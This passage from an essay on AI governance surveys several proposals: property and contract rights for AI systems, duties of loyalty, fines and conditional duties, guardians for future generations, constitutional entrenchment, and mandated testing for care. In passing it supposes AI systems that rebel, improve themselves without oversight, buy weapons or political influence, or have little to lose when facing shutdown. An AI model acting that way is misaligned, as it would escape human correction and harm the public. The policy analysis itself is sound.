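Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems contract and property rights too early than too late. An early grant would show that people meant to cooperate, because they would be giving up AI labor they could have taken without payment. Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that people would quickly unite to withdraw these rights after a frightening incident. That possibility might make the commitment less convincing to an AI system that read both arguments.

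Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same rights. But a company may have little reason to spend billions training an AI system that then keeps its own wages, and Filan has asked whether the idea is secretly a proposal to pause AI development. Assadi suggests that companies could train AI systems to hand over their pay voluntarily, or that the law could give a company a share of what its system earns. The second idea seems more workable because, as Filan pointed out, a company that could reliably train an AI system to give away its money could probably also train it not to rebel, and would have much less need of the scheme.

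Legislatures could impose duties of loyalty without giving AI systems any rights. A lawyer or trustee must put the client's interests first, and the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding people's data should have similar duties. For now, such a duty would have to fall on the company that runs the AI system. It would make AI systems more useful as hired agents, but a perfectly loyal agent would also serve a client who wanted to harm other people. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose limiting that danger by training AI agents to obey the law.

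Salib and Goldstein would add penalties. An AI system that owns nothing and expects its owner to switch it off has little to lose, but one with property can be fined. They would also make an AI system's rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. It would have to disclose how it used its computing power, much as listed companies publish accounts. These measures work only while someone is strong enough to enforce them.

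A guardian with legal standing could bring cases when AI systems harmed people who did not know it or could not afford to sue. Several countries have tried something similar for future generations. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for them in 2001 but never replaced the first one, whose term ended in 2006. Hungary elected an independent ombudsman in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy's job in 2012. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, but the commissioner can do little more than advise and review. People alive today could at least vote against politicians who tried to abolish their guardian. The guardian would be safer still if it had its own endowment and used AI advocates from several developers, so that a flaw in one model would not affect them all.

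Some protections could go into constitutions. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish its guarantee of human dignity. Such a clause can restrain a majority that changes its mind, but not a group strong enough to ignore the constitution. It can also preserve mistakes. Another commenter on Arnold's post imagined someone in 1712 seeing the first steam engines and trying to plan for everything that would follow, including radio, nuclear weapons and Twitter. Lawmakers who wanted to entrench something now would do better to choose a few simple rules, such as a right to refuse treatment and a right to replace one's guardian, than to design a whole society.

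The most direct step would be for developers to train AI systems to care about people, test each new version for that care, and not release any version that had lost it. The compassion that Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained into a small model faded with further training, so a company would have to keep checking. That would take time and money, and a competitor that skipped the work could release its model sooner. Developers who wanted to do the work would therefore have good reason to ask for a law requiring it of everyone.
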